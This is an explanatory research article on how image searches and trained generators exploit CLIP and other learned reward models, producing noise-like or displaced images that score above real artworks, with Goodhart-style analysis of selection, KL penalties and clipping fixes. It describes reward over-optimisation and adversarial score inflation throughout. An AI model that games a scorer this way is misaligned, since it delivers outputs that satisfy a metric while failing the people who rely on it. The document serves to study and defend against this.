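Three searches optimised images against a large version of CLIP. The first used gradient ascent, starting from a random image and changing every pixel freely for 1,000 steps. The second was a bounded version of the first. It started from an existing picture and also took 1,000 steps, but after each one it brought any pixel value that had moved more than 15 brightness levels from the original back within that limit. The third used evolution and didn't need access to CLIP's weights. It varied 7,056 numbers fed into the decoder of Stable Diffusion, the part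 of the image generator that turns a compressed representation into a picture. It ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, or more than half a million images.

| Image | Scores with the ten titles | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| The real artworks, each with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 | The artworks |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 | Noise |
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 to 0.55 | Like noise |
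| Bounded gradient steps | 0.45 to 0.49 | An ordinary picture with odd patterns |
| Evolution | 0.32 to 0.38 | Unrecognisable, grainy patterns |

All three images scored higher than the real artworks. Two were far ahead, but the evolved image beat *Las Meninas* by too little to show in two decimal places. The researchers described the images without running a rating study, but it would be hard to argue that one noisy picture depicts ten different artworks.

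Ordinary noise scored about as low for the titles as the wrong painting did, so looking like noise is not enough for a high score. For the correct description, "Random noise image", the noise scored 0.28, about as high as a typical painting with its title. The image from gradient ascent scored 0.24 for that text, even though it scored about 0.4 higher than the noise for the titles. The search must therefore have moved the image's embedding towards something the ten titles have in common, not just towards text in general.

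The geometry leads to the same conclusion. An image embedding can't point close to ten unrelated title embeddings at once. If the ten title embeddings were all at right angles to each other, no image could score more than $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with every one of them. For an image to score 0.54 with all ten, the titles must have an average cosine of at least 0.21 with each other. All ten prompts named an artwork and its artist, so some similarity is expected.

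Scores can go higher than those in the table. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same ten titles and the same version of CLIP, but started from a picture of sunflowers and optimised it for up to 50,000 steps. They raised the average of the ten scores while penalising uneven scores and pixel values outside the normal range. The average reached nearly 0.66, and the score for "Mona Lisa" reached 0.709.

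Freiberger and colleagues also compared generated images with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog and kinds of vehicle. They made each image to match 25 of the class names at once. The image from gradient ascent outscored 99.92% of the real photographs from those classes, the bounded image 99.76% and the evolved image 97.92%. Even when the bounded search had to match all 1,000 names, its images scored at least as high as most of the photographs.

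The images also scored highly for class names the search had not used. Across the other 975 classes, the three images outscored between 74% and 89% of the real photographs on average. In another test, the researchers took the more specific terms under a word such as "dog" or "vegetable" and made an image to match half of them. The image scored only slightly lower for most of the other half. A search for one prompt may therefore produce an image that CLIP also matches to many related prompts.

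BLIP and SigLIP, later models that also learned to match images with text, have the same problem. Bounded searches against both produced images that scored well above real photographs. Adversarial images were somewhat less successful against a version of CLIP with an older type of image encoder, where they scored about the same as real ones. The images lost most of their advantage when the researchers shifted the image and text embeddings closer together, which supports the idea that the modality gap plays a part.

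### How large a change it takes

Liu and colleagues needed only a tiny change to raise a photograph's score. Freiberger and colleagues, however, got poor results when they limited changes to 10 brightness steps or fewer, so they used 15. They took the poor results as a sign that such images have to be far from natural ones.

At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues raised the score for one text, while the bounded search had to raise it for ten or more at once, and a change that helps with one title may hurt with another. If the slopes for ten titles were unrelated and normally distributed, the best shared change would raise each score by only about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or a third, of what the same budget could achieve for a single title. Real titles have something in common, so the true penalty is probably smaller. The bounded search also had to raise each score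 from around 0.13, which is typical for an unrelated picture, to above 0.33, while any clear rise was enough for Liu and colleagues to make their point.

The two results are therefore compatible. A small change can be enough to raise the score for one prompt, but beating the real match for many prompts takes a larger change. Running the bounded search on one title at a time, with several limits, would show how much of the difference comes from the number of prompts.

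An image can also be close to a natural picture in its pixels but far from it in its embedding. Freiberger and colleagues compared the embedding of their bounded image with that of the picture it started from. The two pictures look much alike to a person, apart from the odd patterns, but their embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.29.

Pixel-level changes can't account for every adversarial image. DeepMind's program for "scream" drew with strokes and couldn't adjust 150,000 pixel values separately. If its late drawings were adversarial, their scores came from visible shapes and colours.

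### Noise, real features or unfamiliar images

Optimised images showed visible patterns of this sort before CLIP existed. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to raise the confidence of a classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they evolved the pixels individually, the results looked like television static. Median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. When they instead evolved small programs that draw patterns, which tend to be symmetrical and repetitive, median confidence reached 88% in 5,000 generations.

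People would not have named the objects in these patterns, but many could see the connection once they knew the label. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and can leave out the rest of the object. Repeating a feature also helped raise confidence, which often fell slightly when they erased some of the copies.

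A classifier divides its confidence among its classes, so its confidence in one class can be high simply because the others fit even worse. CLIP's cosine score for an image and a text doesn't depend on any other texts, so an image that scores 0.54 is closer to the text in CLIP's embedding space than the real painting is.

Some adversarial images contain real evidence for the prompt, but too little of it or in the wrong arrangement. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) extends this idea to changes that look like noise. It proposes that photographs contain faint patterns, called non-robust features, that correlate with particular classes even though people don't notice them and a small change can destroy them.

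In one experiment, researchers altered photographs slightly so that a network would assign each one to a wrong class, then labelled them with those wrong classes. Every label looked like a mistake to a person, but new networks trained on these photographs could still classify ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore have contained something useful for classification. The experiment also helps explain why adversarial images made for one network often fool another. The better a type of network learned from the altered photographs, the more often the original network's adversarial images fooled ordinary networks of that type.

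*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how real non-robust features are. In three kinds of training without class labels, these features were hardly usable, while robust features worked nearly as well as complete photographs. Adversarial images made for one kind of training also rarely worked on networks trained another way. On this view, non-robust features are shortcuts that suit a particular training task. CLIP learned from captions rather than class labels, so any such shortcuts it relies on may differ from those of an ordinary classifier.

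A competing explanation is that the noise is a side effect of how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. CLIP uses 512 numbers to represent far more than 512 concepts, so strengthening one concept in an image will slightly affect others. Suppose the direction for "scream" overlaps a little with those of several hundred textures. An image with a trace of every texture could then get a high score for "scream" without containing anything like a scream. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), adversarial changes look like noise because they act on many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

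The evidence that superposition is a cause comes from classifiers and artificial models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and presents it as an addition to older explanations.

This explanation may also conflict less with the features account than it seems to. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers chose which features were robust. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes dropped exactly the non-robust features, so they had fewer features to represent and those features overlapped less. Non-robust features may therefore be part of the reason that features overlap so much in networks.

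A third explanation, which is incomplete, is that adversarial images may score highly because they lie outside the range of images on which the scorer learned. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake elsewhere, and Freiberger and colleagues' results fit this description. Unfamiliarity makes an error possible, but it doesn't explain why the error is a high score for "Mona Lisa". Random noise is at least as far from ordinary photographs, and it scores only 0.12 to 0.18 with the titles of paintings.

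The explanations probably apply to different images. Overlapping features seem to best explain the noise-like images from a pixel search, while isolated but real features seem to best explain patterns such as the starfish and the baseball. Colour seems to be one such feature in Chen and colleagues' images. Turning them grey cut their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original photographs, so fine colour patterns seem to have produced much of the gain in score.

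This distinction matters when checking a result with a second scorer. A second scorer trained on similar images may also give the image a high score if the first responded to a real pattern in web images, but is more likely to give it a low score if the error came from an accidental overlap. Nguyen and colleagues found both outcomes. Some of their images got at least 99.99% confidence from two different networks, while others worked only on the network used to make them.

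Optimising for a high score can also produce a recognisable image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, changed an image by adding patterns at resolutions from coarse to fine. Even against ordinary CLIP models, the changes looked like what the text described. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from random noise and raised CLIP's cosine similarity while randomly transforming the image at each step and penalising rough textures. For "Panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" they got a recognisable panda scientist. CLIP gives high scores to both recognisable pictures and noise, and the kinds of changes a search is allowed to make strongly affect which it finds.

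## How a search comes to find the scorer's errors

Images that score highly without matching the prompt do no harm until a search finds them. A search that only picks the highest-scoring image from a ready-made batch may never find one, and its picks can keep matching the prompt better as long as the score rises. Whether its picks keep improving depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

### Picking the best of a batch

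Suppose a generator makes many images for one prompt, and each image's score is its human fit plus an error:

$$S=F+E$$

Let $F$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A high score can then come from a good match, a lucky error or some of both. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of it is real. When both averages are 0, it reduces to

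$$\mathbb{E}[F\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

When fit and error have equal variances, half of any score is fit on average. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt2$, so the highest-scoring of 10,000 images has a score of about 5.4 and a fit of about 2.7.

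The best of only 100 images has a score of about 3.5 and a fit of about 1.8, so the larger batch gives a better match as well as a higher score. Choosing by $F$ directly would find an image with a fit of 3.85 among the 10,000, so the errors remove nearly 30% of the possible gain. A noisier scorer would lose more of it. If the errors had nine times the variance of fit, the winner's fit would be only about 1.2, but that is still above average and still grows with the size of the batch. Something else must therefore explain a decline like the one in DeepMind's run for "scream".

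### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose that most images' scores have no error, but one image in 1,000 contains a pattern that adds 20 to its score. The table shows the winner's average fit in both cases.

| Images in the batch | Fit with normal errors | Fit with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

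Suppose one image in 1,000 has a pattern that the scorer mistakenly rates above any real match to the prompt. A batch of 100 usually has no such image, so the best match scores highest. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and an image with the pattern then scores highest however poorly it matches the prompt. In a batch of a million, about 1,000 images have the pattern, and the best match among them scores highest.

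Fit recovers in this example only because no error is larger than 20. With heavy-tailed errors, larger batches keep turning up larger errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ as $x$ grows. Suppose we keep only the options that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of fit and have a much heavier tail than fit does, the average fit of the surviving options returns to what it was without selection. (The proof needs a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail.) This happens because a very high total nearly always comes from one huge error alongside an ordinary fit. If the errors are independent and have a thinner tail than any exponential, as normal errors do, average fit instead rises without limit,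 provided that fit itself has no upper limit.

A cosine can't exceed 1, so CLIP's errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to sufficiently large values. They tested two reward models for language. Each scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and one also scored 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random tokens. A search for high-scoring strings also found only modest gains.

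They didn't test image scorers. CLIP's errors can be large, as with the noise-like image that outscored ten artworks, but an ordinary image generator would almost never produce such an image by chance. Best-of-n selection is therefore unlikely to find one, since it can only choose among images the generator produces, but a search that follows the slope of the score can build one pixel by pixel.

Errors don't need a heavy tail to cause a decline if their size depends on fit. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, fit is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes errors only on images whose fit is within one standard deviation of the average, and those errors are normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only images that score at least 1 gives an average fit of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers it to 0.57, and a threshold of 3 lowers it to 0.34, because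 images that score 3 are much more often middling ones with a large positive error than excellent matches. At still higher thresholds the average slowly climbs towards 1, not towards 0 as the paper states. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors that depend on quality also explain the decline Gao and colleagues saw in language models, even though the reward models Kwa's team tested seem to have thin tails.

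### An exploit that takes up room

Most searches keep reworking a picture instead of choosing from a finished batch. They can find an exploit, a feature that raises the score without improving the picture's match to the text. If the exploit takes up room in the picture, it may displace the parts people recognise.

Suppose a share $r$ of a picture goes to recognisable content and a share $a$ to the exploit, with $r+a=1$. Human fit is $r$, and the score is

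$$0.3\,(1-e^{-4r})+0.5a$$

The numbers are invented, but the first term behaves as one might expect of CLIP. It levels off near 0.3, the usual score for a real match, and each addition of recognisable content raises it less than the one before. For example, adding more tiger features to a picture that already clearly shows a tiger raises the score little. The exploit, by contrast, raises the score at a constant rate.

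Before the search finds the exploit, the best it can do is $r=1$, which scores 0.29. From there, replacing a hundredth of the picture with the exploit lowers the score by only 0.0002 through lost content and raises it by 0.005. The search therefore keeps replacing content until the two rates are equal, when $1.2e^{-4r}=0.5$, or $r\approx0.22$, and the score is 0.57. Human fit rises to 1 and then falls to 0.22, while the score rises throughout. Some of the subject remains because a picture made entirely of the exploit would score only 0.5.

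Even a weak exploit can displace real content. If the last term were $0.1a$, a picture made only of the exploit would score 0.1, far below a real match, but the highest-scoring split would still give the exploit 38% of the picture. A little nonsense only has to add more to the score than the content it replaces, even if the scorer rates pure nonsense below a real match. An exploit that takes up no room, such as an invisible change to the pixels, would raise the score without lowering fit.

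In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a real case of displacement. They trained image generators to show requested words correctly. As training went on, lettering filled more and more of the image, until most of the rest of the prompted scene was gone. The target was the accuracy of the lettering, not a learned score for the whole prompt, but the lettering crowded out other content just as the exploit does in the example.

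### The measured curves from language models

The most careful measurements of such a rise and fall are those that Gao and colleagues made on language models in 2022, with a larger scorer standing in for people. The best-of-n curve given earlier has a counterpart for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is again the distance from the model's original answers, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The second curve peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Meanwhile the target score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

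The term $\alpha d$ resembles selection with normal errors, where part of each gain is real. The term with $\beta$, which produces the decline, shrank steadily as the target scorer grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Scorers trained on more comparisons were also less prone to over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached the turning point at almost the same distance, which is some evidence that a better generator doesn't necessarily exploit a scorer sooner.

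These curves can't show where the turning point is for CLIP. Their constants come from language scorers, and $d$ measures a change in a model's output, so it has no direct meaning for a search that edits a single drawing. The larger scorer, which was used in place of human judges, also produced the labels used to train the smaller ones, so the curves wouldn't show any mistakes it made in predicting people's judgments.

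### What the search can draw

The search space determines which of the scorer's errors a search can find. Fernando and colleagues tried several ways of encoding a picture in a genotype. Smooth closed curves, which the program filled with colour, worked very well. Simple geometric figures and shapes like Tangram pieces on a grid worked less well. Setting each pixel separately was worst, because evolution found images that scored highly but looked nothing like the prompt.

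This ranking is the team's own judgement, unsupported by ratings or matched scores, and it mixes two standards. They call an encoding good if evolution can quickly raise its score, yet they rejected free pixels because of how the pictures looked. They also introduced random distortions to limit the problem with pixels and kept them for the later encodings, so the distortions may account for some of the improvement credited to the shapes.

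Using shapes should still help. A pixel search raises the score by adding up thousands of tiny effects. Recolouring a filled shape changes all its pixels in the same direction, so many of those effects cancel. A search over shapes therefore can produce few of the fine patterns behind noise-like adversarial images.

Restricting the search to shapes may rule out meaningless static, but it still allows errors made of visible shapes and colours, such as a picture that has a tiger's stripes but doesn't show a tiger. A restricted search may even find these errors faster. In Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's experiments, for example, images made by pattern-drawing programs reached high confidence much sooner than images whose pixels could vary freely.

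The number of shapes also matters. Tian and Ha fitted 10, 25, 50 and 200 transparent triangles to several prompts, running 2,000 steps each time. The search had 100 numbers to adjust with 10 triangles and 2,000 with 200. Results were good up to at least 50 triangles but mixed at 200, where the picture improved for a prompt about a corporate headquarters but was poor for "A picture of Tokyo".

Tian and Ha suspect that the Tokyo picture is poor because the search had trouble composing so many triangles that overlap and hide one another, even though they had limited each triangle to 10% opacity to reduce this problem. The search also had four times as many numbers to adjust as with 50 triangles, in the same number of steps. Another possible explanation is over-optimisation, with the extra triangles giving the search too much freedom. The paper doesn't give the final scores, which would help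 to decide between these explanations. If the picture scored lower than the version with 50 triangles, the search got stuck. If it scored higher, the extra triangles probably helped the search to exploit CLIP.

In a second experiment, the target was a particular picture, such as the Mona Lisa, and the program measured the difference pixel by pixel. Extra triangles always improved the result, so the method can handle 200 triangles when the target is exact. But those runs had 10,000 steps, five times as many as the runs with CLIP, so they don't rule out that the search with CLIP got stuck.

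### Whether evolution is safer than following gradients

An evolutionary search gets only one number for each image it tries, so it needs many more images than gradient ascent to find an error that depends on thousands of pixels. It could also be less prone to such errors, because some evolutionary methods optimise a smoothed version of the score.

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, give the formula for a method of this kind. The search makes $K$ altered copies of its current settings $z$ by adding random changes $\sigma\epsilon_i$. If $R_i$ is the score of the $i$-th copy and $\bar R$ the average, it estimates the direction of improvement as

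$$g\approx\frac{1}{(K-1)\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i-\bar R)\,\epsilon_i$$

Changes with above-average scores count towards the direction, and those with below-average scores count against it. The result estimates the slope of the average score in a neighbourhood of $z$ whose size depends on $\sigma$. A tiny region of very high scores hardly affects that average, so the search may miss it, whereas gradient ascent could climb into it. Tian and Ha's method is also of this kind.

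Smoothing doesn't help against an error that extends over many similar pictures, such as a colour scheme that raises the score wherever it appears. Not all evolutionary methods smooth the score, either. DeepMind's tournaments compared two raw scores at a time, and they still produced adversarial images when they could change pixels freely.

Pereira Neto, Correia and Machado compared evolution with the gradient method Adam and found that evolution isn't even slower in a small enough search space. In other runs, which show a side effect of the stronger search, they optimised the images only for beauty, as measured by a trained aesthetic scorer, and recorded CLIP's score.

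| Images | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.75 | 0.278 |
| Adam | 7.21 | 0.260 |
| Evolution | 8.01 | 0.231 |

Evolution raised the aesthetic score more than Adam did, but it also reduced the match between image and prompt more, both in total and per aesthetic point gained (about 0.021 compared with 0.012). This doesn't prove that evolution is the more harmful method, since later points may reduce the match more than earlier ones, and Adam never reached as high an aesthetic score. A fair test would stop both searches at the same aesthetic score and ask people to rate the images.

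The existing comparisons don't do this. Freiberger and colleagues gave their gradient and evolutionary searches different search spaces. Tian and Ha ran both methods on pictures made of 200 triangles, but judged the results by eye. They thought both sets of pictures fitted their prompts and that evolution produced clearer shapes and boundaries.

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training an image generator against a reward model. One follows the reward model's gradient back through the generator, and the other, reinforcement learning, uses only the scores. They describe reinforcement learning as less prone to over-optimisation but needing more samples. When they raised the number of updates in each round of one reinforcement-learning method from 2 to 100, it learned faster, but its images did worse on held-out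 scorers than those of the slower version at the same training score. So speed itself may do harm, even at the same final score. However, the study trained against aesthetic and preference scores, and it tested the images with held-out scorers rather than people.

Gao and colleagues also found that the comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-n depends on the measure used. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original language model, which makes it look inefficient. At equal target scores the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually peaked at a higher rating from the larger scorer. For images too, the distance moved or the computing time may be a poor guide to which method exploits a scorer more.

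The evidence suggests that evolution is slower than gradient ascent when it has to adjust many pixels, but not that it is safer at a given score.

### Penalties for moving away from the original generator

A search that trains a generator can change everything it produces, so researchers often limit how far it may move. A common method subtracts a penalty from the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[s(x,y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

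Here $p_0$ is the probability of each image under the original generator, $p$ is its probability under the trained one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the generator closer to its starting point. He and colleagues give the ideal result, which multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{s/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

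The penalty therefore works well against errors that are rare under the original generator and not too large, but it does little against an error that the generator already makes fairly often. With $\lambda=0.02$, a lead of 0.1 in score makes an image about 150 times more common relative to its rivals. If the original generator makes an adversarial image a billion times less often than a good match, the adversarial image needs a lead of 0.41 to become equally common. With $\lambda=0.01$ it needs only 0.21, and the noise-like image from Freiberger and colleagues' gradient search beat most of the real artworks by more than that.

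Limiting divergence from the original model cannot prevent over-optimisation when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that training can then raise the average score by any amount with almost no divergence, by making enormous errors slightly more common. Suppose an exploit worth 100 points appears in one in a million outputs. Training the model to produce it once in a hundred outputs adds about 1 point to the average score, at a divergence of only about 0.08. Nearly all outputs stay the same, so the average match between image and text hardly changes. A bounded score such as CLIP's cannot rise without limit, but it can still be over-optimised.

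In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty gave no measurable improvement in the larger scorer's rating at a given distance from the original model. It acted much like stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Zhang and colleagues tested a penalty on image generators and found that another remedy did better on a held-out scorer. Their method trains a small helper network to estimate the value of half-finished images, and the remedy is to reset its active parts periodically. They were surprised to find that resetting the inactive parts made over-optimisation worse.

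### Limits on each update

Another approach limits the change in each training update instead of the total distance. The generators that Wang and colleagues studied make an image by removing noise in several steps. In each round of training, the program makes a group of images for the same prompt and scores them. It then makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and those that led to below-average ones less likely. To keep the changes small, it calculates the ratio $\rho$ of each step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. A limit called clipping is meant to stop the program from pushing $\rho$ further once it leaves a narrow band around 1.

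Wang and colleagues found that the upper limit hardly ever took effect. Each noise-removal step adds a random amount $\epsilon$ to a predicted average. If training has shifted that average by $\Delta\mu$, then

$$\log\rho=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The second term averages to zero, but the first is always negative, so the ratio tends to stay below 1. Training could keep reinforcing the steps behind high-scoring images without reaching the limit. The repair removes the first term and rescales the second, so that the same limit suits every step. It also evens out the influence of the steps on training, which had differed by a factor of about 20.

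The experiments compared ordinary and repaired training on two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux.1-dev. One target was GenEval, a set of rules for checking the number, colour and position of objects. The other was the accuracy of lettering. The last two columns show the average score from three held-out reward models for image quality, scaled so that the original generator's score is 1.

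| Generator and target | Target score, ordinary | Target score, repaired | Held-out average, ordinary | Held-out average, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, objects | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion, lettering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flux, objects | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux, lettering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The repaired training reached almost the same target scores with much less damage, though Stable Diffusion trained on objects still ended well below its starting quality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't remove the reward model's own errors.

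People also compared 100 pairs of images for each of the two targets, judging image quality, text alignment and overall quality. The paper concludes that the repaired method was clearly better in image quality and overall quality, but doesn't conclude this about text alignment, the criterion closest to human fit. The comparisons support the repair, but because they compared one trained generator with another, they can't show when either began to match its prompts less well.

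### Searching the noise or the prompt's representation

Some recent methods search the generator's inputs instead of changing its weights. These generators turn random starting noise into a picture, and some starting noises give better pictures. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) treats finding a good one as a search problem. Its simplest method, random search, is best-of-n over starting noises, and it was highly effective in the paper's first tests. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) warns that random search can overfit to the scorer's biases. To guard against this, the paper also uses a local search that starts from one noise and tries others close to it.

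The normal-error example gives no reason to think that a local search is safer in general. Repeated small steps can lead further from typical images than a single batch would, unless something keeps the noise typical. He and colleagues build such a limit into their evolutionary method. To alter a starting noise $x$, they mix it with fresh noise $\epsilon$:

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,x+\beta\epsilon$$

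The square root keeps the total variance at 1, so a random starting noise remains ordinary after the change, though selection can still favour unusual noises.

When He and colleagues used CLIP's score as the target, a separate aesthetic score fell, but by less than it did with a rival method that gradually discards low-scoring candidates. They think their search resists exploitation "to some extent" because it keeps its candidates varied. People in their study rated only videos, which were made with a different scorer as the target, so the study didn't test this explanation with human ratings of images.

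Kim and colleagues avoid a new search for each image by training a network once to adjust the starting noise. Scores from the finished images serve as feedback, and the generator stays fixed. The adjustment changes the direction of the noise but not its length. They also prove an upper bound on the KL divergence between the adjusted and original noise, and penalise the size of the adjustments to keep that bound small. The same bound applies to the images, because passing both noise distributions through the same generator can't increase the divergence between them.

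In one test they trained on a combination of CLIP's score and three reward models, then checked the images with GenEval, which they had not used in training. The GenEval score rose from 0.67 to 0.70, with better counting and no change in colour accuracy. This suggests the adjusted images really matched their prompts a little better, although GenEval is an automatic check and covers only simple properties of objects.

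Searching the internal representation of the prompt, as Pereira Neto and colleagues did, has no comparable safeguard. Their search could move to representations that no written prompt would produce, and their method did not penalise this. When they optimised for CLIP's score alone, it rose a great deal, but they found the changes in the images subtle and hard to judge. They point out that the original images already showed most of what the prompts described, so there may have been little room for a better match, in which case much of the increase in score was error.

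## What people saw when the score was pushed up

Few researchers have asked people to rate images from several stages of the same search. Most human tests compare the finished images of two methods, and most long training runs rely on automatic measures. The one clear report that people rated the images as fitting the text less well dates from October 2026 and concerns a scorer other than CLIP. The human evidence on CLIP shows only that a higher score doesn't always mean a better match.

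### Steering a generator with CLIP

OpenAI ran the best-known test in 2021 on GLIDE, a generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared two ways of steering each step towards the prompt. CLIP guidance is a form of gradient ascent. It shifts the generator's predicted average $\mu$ for the next, less noisy image up the slope of CLIP's score:

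$$\hat\mu=\mu+k\,\Sigma\,\nabla_x\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the variance of the random noise at that step, and $k$ is the strength of the guidance. Classifier-free guidance needs no scorer. The generator predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the image once with the prompt $y$ and once with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x,\varnothing)+k\,\big(\epsilon(x,y)-\epsilon(x,\varnothing)\big)$$

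CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance. The team suspected that it was finding adversarial images, so they showed people pairs of images and asked which one better matched a caption or which one looked more like a photograph. A tie counted as half a win for each. The team collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted them into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

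| Method | Match to caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

These ratings imply that classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance on matching the caption about 62% of the time, and that CLIP guidance would beat no guidance about 69% of the time. CLIP guidance therefore improved caption matching, but less than classifier-free guidance did, even though CLIP guidance could reach the highest scores. CLIP guidance also added almost no realism, and would beat no guidance on that measure only 52% of the time.

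OpenAI trained a CLIP model on noisy images for the steering, and measured the results with a different one, the public ViT-B/16 version. If the steered images were adversarial, they must have got misleadingly high scores from a model that was not used to steer them, perhaps because the two models were trained partly on the same data. A second CLIP model is therefore a doubtful check on images steered with the first.

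The scores and the ratings come from somewhat different images. Nichol and colleagues measured CLIP scores on images 64 pixels wide, over a range of guidance strengths. People rated images that a second network had enlarged to 256 pixels wide, at only one guidance strength for each method. Enlarging could have blurred or changed the fine patterns in an adversarial image. The ratings still contradict the order of the scores, but they don't measure how much of any one image's score was error.

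The closest thing to a test for a turning point is the earlier round of ratings that the team used to choose those strengths. Raters compared images made at different strengths and preferred 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. If people's ratings of caption fit fell above 2.0 while the CLIP score kept rising, CLIP guidance was over-optimising. But the team chose a single best strength for both realism and caption fit, so they may have settled on 2.0 because images looked less realistic above it. They also collected only 500 caption comparisons at this stage, half as many as in the main test. For both reasons, the ratings only hint at a turning point in caption fit.

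GLIDE's comparison with DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator, gives rare human evidence on best-of-n selection. GLIDE won 83% of the caption comparisons against unselected DALL-E images, but only 71% when CLIP picked DALL-E's best images. (For the sample images in the paper, CLIP chose one from 256.) Selection raised DALL-E's Elo score by about 120 points, not much less than the 135 that CLIP guidance added to GLIDE. At a less random setting of DALL-E, selection reduced GLIDE's share from 80% to 69%. Selection hardly affected realism, where GLIDE's share went from 91% to 89% at the first setting and from 84% to 87% at the second.

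### Larger batches and longer training

By 2024 researchers had several scorers trained on human preferences, and many were using them to train generators. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) first tested how well such scorers agree with people on ordinary generated images. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 27,500 images, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three annotators labelled each image as a good or bad match to its prompt, and the majority label was used. Annotators were instructed to count poor image quality only if it affected the match. About 42% of the images were labelled good matches.

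The table shows how often each scorer gave a good image a higher score than a bad one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 50%. ImageReward and PickScore are reward models, while CLIP and BLIP-2 learned from images and captions without human ratings.

| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting, such as "three deer" | Two objects, such as "a cat and a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1% | 59.5% | 71.7% |
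| BLIP-2 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 65.7% | 77.4% |
| PickScore | 74.7% | 73.1% | 78.5% |

The reward models did better throughout, but they still often gave a bad image the higher score. CLIP was only slightly better than chance when the prompt specified a number.

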